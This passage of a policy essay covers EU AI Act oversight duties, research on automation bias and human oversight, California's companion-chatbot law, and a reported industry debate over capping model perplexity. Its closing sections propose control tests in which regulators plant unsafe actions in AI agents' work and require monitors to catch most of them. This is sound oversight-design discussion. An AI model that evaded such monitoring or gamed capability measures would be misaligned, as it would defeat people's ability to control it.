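A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 combines the two views in one rule. It covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not market a system made for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that a model has no information about consent. Lawmakers address this by having providers combine safeguards in the model, such as training it to refuse, with safeguards around it, such as detecting abuse.

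### What Article 14 requires of overseers

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people a deployer puts in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
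- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

Suppose a recruiter sees that a hiring system gave an applicant 42 out of 100. An inspector can check in minutes that the recruiter's screen has an override and a stop button. The inspector would find it much harder to check whether the recruiter knows what 42 means, suspects that the system has penalised a career break, and would notice if it had started doing so last week. The answers depend on the recruiter's knowledge, workload and habits as well as the system's design.

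Automation bias is the most surprising item, because few laws name a psychological bias. The duty is only to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, and people who are aware of it can still have it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether lawmakers should have regulated the risk itself rather than awareness of it. They also think the Act puts too much of this duty on providers, since over-reliance depends on the workplace too. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

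Article 26 partly fills the gap by requiring deployers to give overseers training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. A recruiter who has to check 400 applications in a day could have all the listed powers but no time to use them.

When a system identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from this check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A second person helps only if they judge the match for themselves.

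### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms often give people a job they can't do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise officials' discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, and Green argues that the evidence is against this.

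Some of the evidence comes from *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an experiment Green ran with Yiling Chen. Members of the public predicted how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge its accuracy. Seeing the score also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. These participants weren't judges, but Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. The radiologists who gained nothing on average from AI predictions are further evidence for Green's claim.

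Green's second objection, a political one, is that promising human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the result. He proposes that agencies first show that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. They could then use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

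The best evidence against Green's argument comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about each family, which may be why they did better than Green's argument would suggest. Their success is a reason to test oversight in each workplace, as Green's proposal would require.

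Another reply is that a person who loses a benefit needs someone to appeal to, even if people are bad at catching errors. This is a good argument for an appeals office that can reverse decisions, but not for having an official glance at every case. Another objection is that Green's reviewers are people too, and might approve whatever an agency submits. They would at least have weeks to examine evidence about the whole system, while an overseer may have seconds for each case.

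Article 27 partly matches Green's proposal. A public body must describe its oversight measures before it uses a high-risk system, and must send the results of its assessment to a regulator. It doesn't have to show that the measures work, and the public gets no vote.

### One model, two jobs

Suppose a furniture company buys two products built on exactly the same language model. One writes catalogue copy, and the other ranks applicants for warehouse jobs.

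| Duty under the AI Act | Catalogue copy | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer's duties, including any for systemic risk | yes | yes, the same |
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | yes | yes, though the risks differ |
| Risk management, logging and design for oversight | no | yes, from December 2027 |
| Trained overseers with authority to override | no | yes, from December 2027 |
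| Telling applicants about the system | not applicable | yes, from December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | no | no, unless the employer is a public body or provides public services |

Ranking applicants falls within a listed use, and because it involves profiling, the supplier can't claim an exemption. The European Commission gives as one example a system that ranks candidates for an employment agency, whose caseworkers "may rely heavily" on it to get through large numbers of applications. The distinction in the last row of the table is harder to defend, because only a town council has to assess the effect on applicants' rights, even though an applicant rejected by a private furniture company may lose as much.

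AI used in marketing can also be high-risk. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* places advertisements for the employer's general image outside the high-risk class, provided they aren't tied to a vacancy. A system that chooses who sees an advertisement for a particular job would be high-risk.

The line is least clear when a manager skips the second product and pastes the applications into a general chatbot. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, a general-purpose system can itself count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude such uses in its instructions and marketing. If the provider has excluded them, the furniture company may legally become the provider because it has changed the system's purpose. It would then have to produce technical documentation for a system it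 didn't build, and the original provider would not have to help. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore shift most of the legal burden to the company, even if the model and the manager's behaviour stay the same.

The company already has some duties towards applicants. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, a kind of policy Green criticises. The EU's Court of Justice made that restriction harder to avoid in the 2023 SCHUFA case, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. This test depends on how people use the output, whereas the AI Act's classes depend on what the provider intended.

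### The OECD principles and California's chatbot law

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They aren't binding, but the EU took most of its definition of AI from them. The 2019 text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". In 2023, the OECD replaced this phrase, the definition's only mention of people, with "explicit or implicit objectives", partly because systems can pick up objectives that nobody wrote down.

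The OECD principles themselves concern people much more than the definition does. They call for respect for human rights, for people to know when they are dealing with AI, and for human oversight that also addresses misuse and unintended use. So the OECD, like the EU, defines AI as a machine and judges it by its effects on people. The two are compatible, just as a law can define a car as a vehicle with an engine and still set speed limits by street.

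California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, puts the relationship into the definition. A companion chatbot, under this law, gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A bot that only handles customer service is exempt, even if it runs on the same model. Operators must:

- tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human;
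- have a procedure for conversations about suicide, which includes referring users to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time. The duties are clear enough for a court to enforce, because a transcript shows whether the reminder appeared. But Kirk's trials suggest that reminders won't stop users from becoming attached. California's law regulates the interaction but doesn't require anyone to measure whether users are better off. The annual referral figure is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that a chatbot had become better at noticing distress or that more of its users were distressed.

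### The proposal to limit perplexity

AI companies themselves began to argue about limits in late 2026. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reports a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

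perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

N is the number of pieces of text in the test, and each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Suppose the test has four pieces, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

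Perplexity is a property of the model and the chosen text. A company can calculate it during training without recruiting anyone, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat the calculation.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as finding software flaws without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit could therefore keep adding dangerous abilities while its model's perplexity stayed the same.

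Perplexity also leaves out how a company uses the model. One agent working for an hour has the same perplexity as the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But someone who holds the property view could accept all of Kaplan's objections and look for a better measure of the machine, so the objections are not relational. The relational part of the dispute is Altman and Brockman's condition that safeguards be adequate, because those safeguards include people who must notice a problem and stop it.

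### What a relational limit would measure

A relational limit could apply to what people can do with a model, or to how well they can control it. The first kind would measure how much the model improves people's ability to do a harmful task. Suppose that 2% of volunteers with no security training can break into a practice network using ordinary tools, and 30% can with the new model. The model adds 28 percentage points, and a regulator could forbid the release of any model that adds more than 10. If AI agents can break in without human help, though, this trial adds little, and testing the model alone is quicker and more informative.

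A limit based on control would be more useful for such agents. The company could plant 1,000 unsafe actions in its agents' work, and the regulator could require staff and monitoring software to stop at least 990 before they do damage. Unlike a fixed perplexity score, this limit would take account of both the agents and the people in charge of them. If the next model worked twice as fast and the staff caught only 900, the company would have to improve its controls or hold the model back. The result would apply only to the oversight arrangement tested, so a customer with two overseers could not rely on a test the developer ran with 50.

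Regulators could enforce some of this before release. The AI Act already allows providers to test many high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, and countries must set up supervised test environments (sandboxes) by August 2027. The Oxford trial collected its data in under eight weeks, so a trial with users need not delay a product by a year. Regulators would still need independent staff to choose the participants and plant the faults, because a company could otherwise select its best overseers for the trial.

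Inexpensive model-level measures would help regulators decide which models need such trials. Article 51 works similarly, since crossing the compute threshold brings extra duties but doesn't ban the model. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces a recital under which a provider should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. A regulator could use that notice to start recruiting trial participants. Perplexity could be a second trigger, alongside tests of dangerous abilities, to catch models that reach a high level with less compute.

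For slower harms, such as emotional attachment and loss of skill, a regulator could allow a limited release to people who agree to follow-up tests. It could then compare them with people still waiting for access, and widen or withdraw the release depending on the results.
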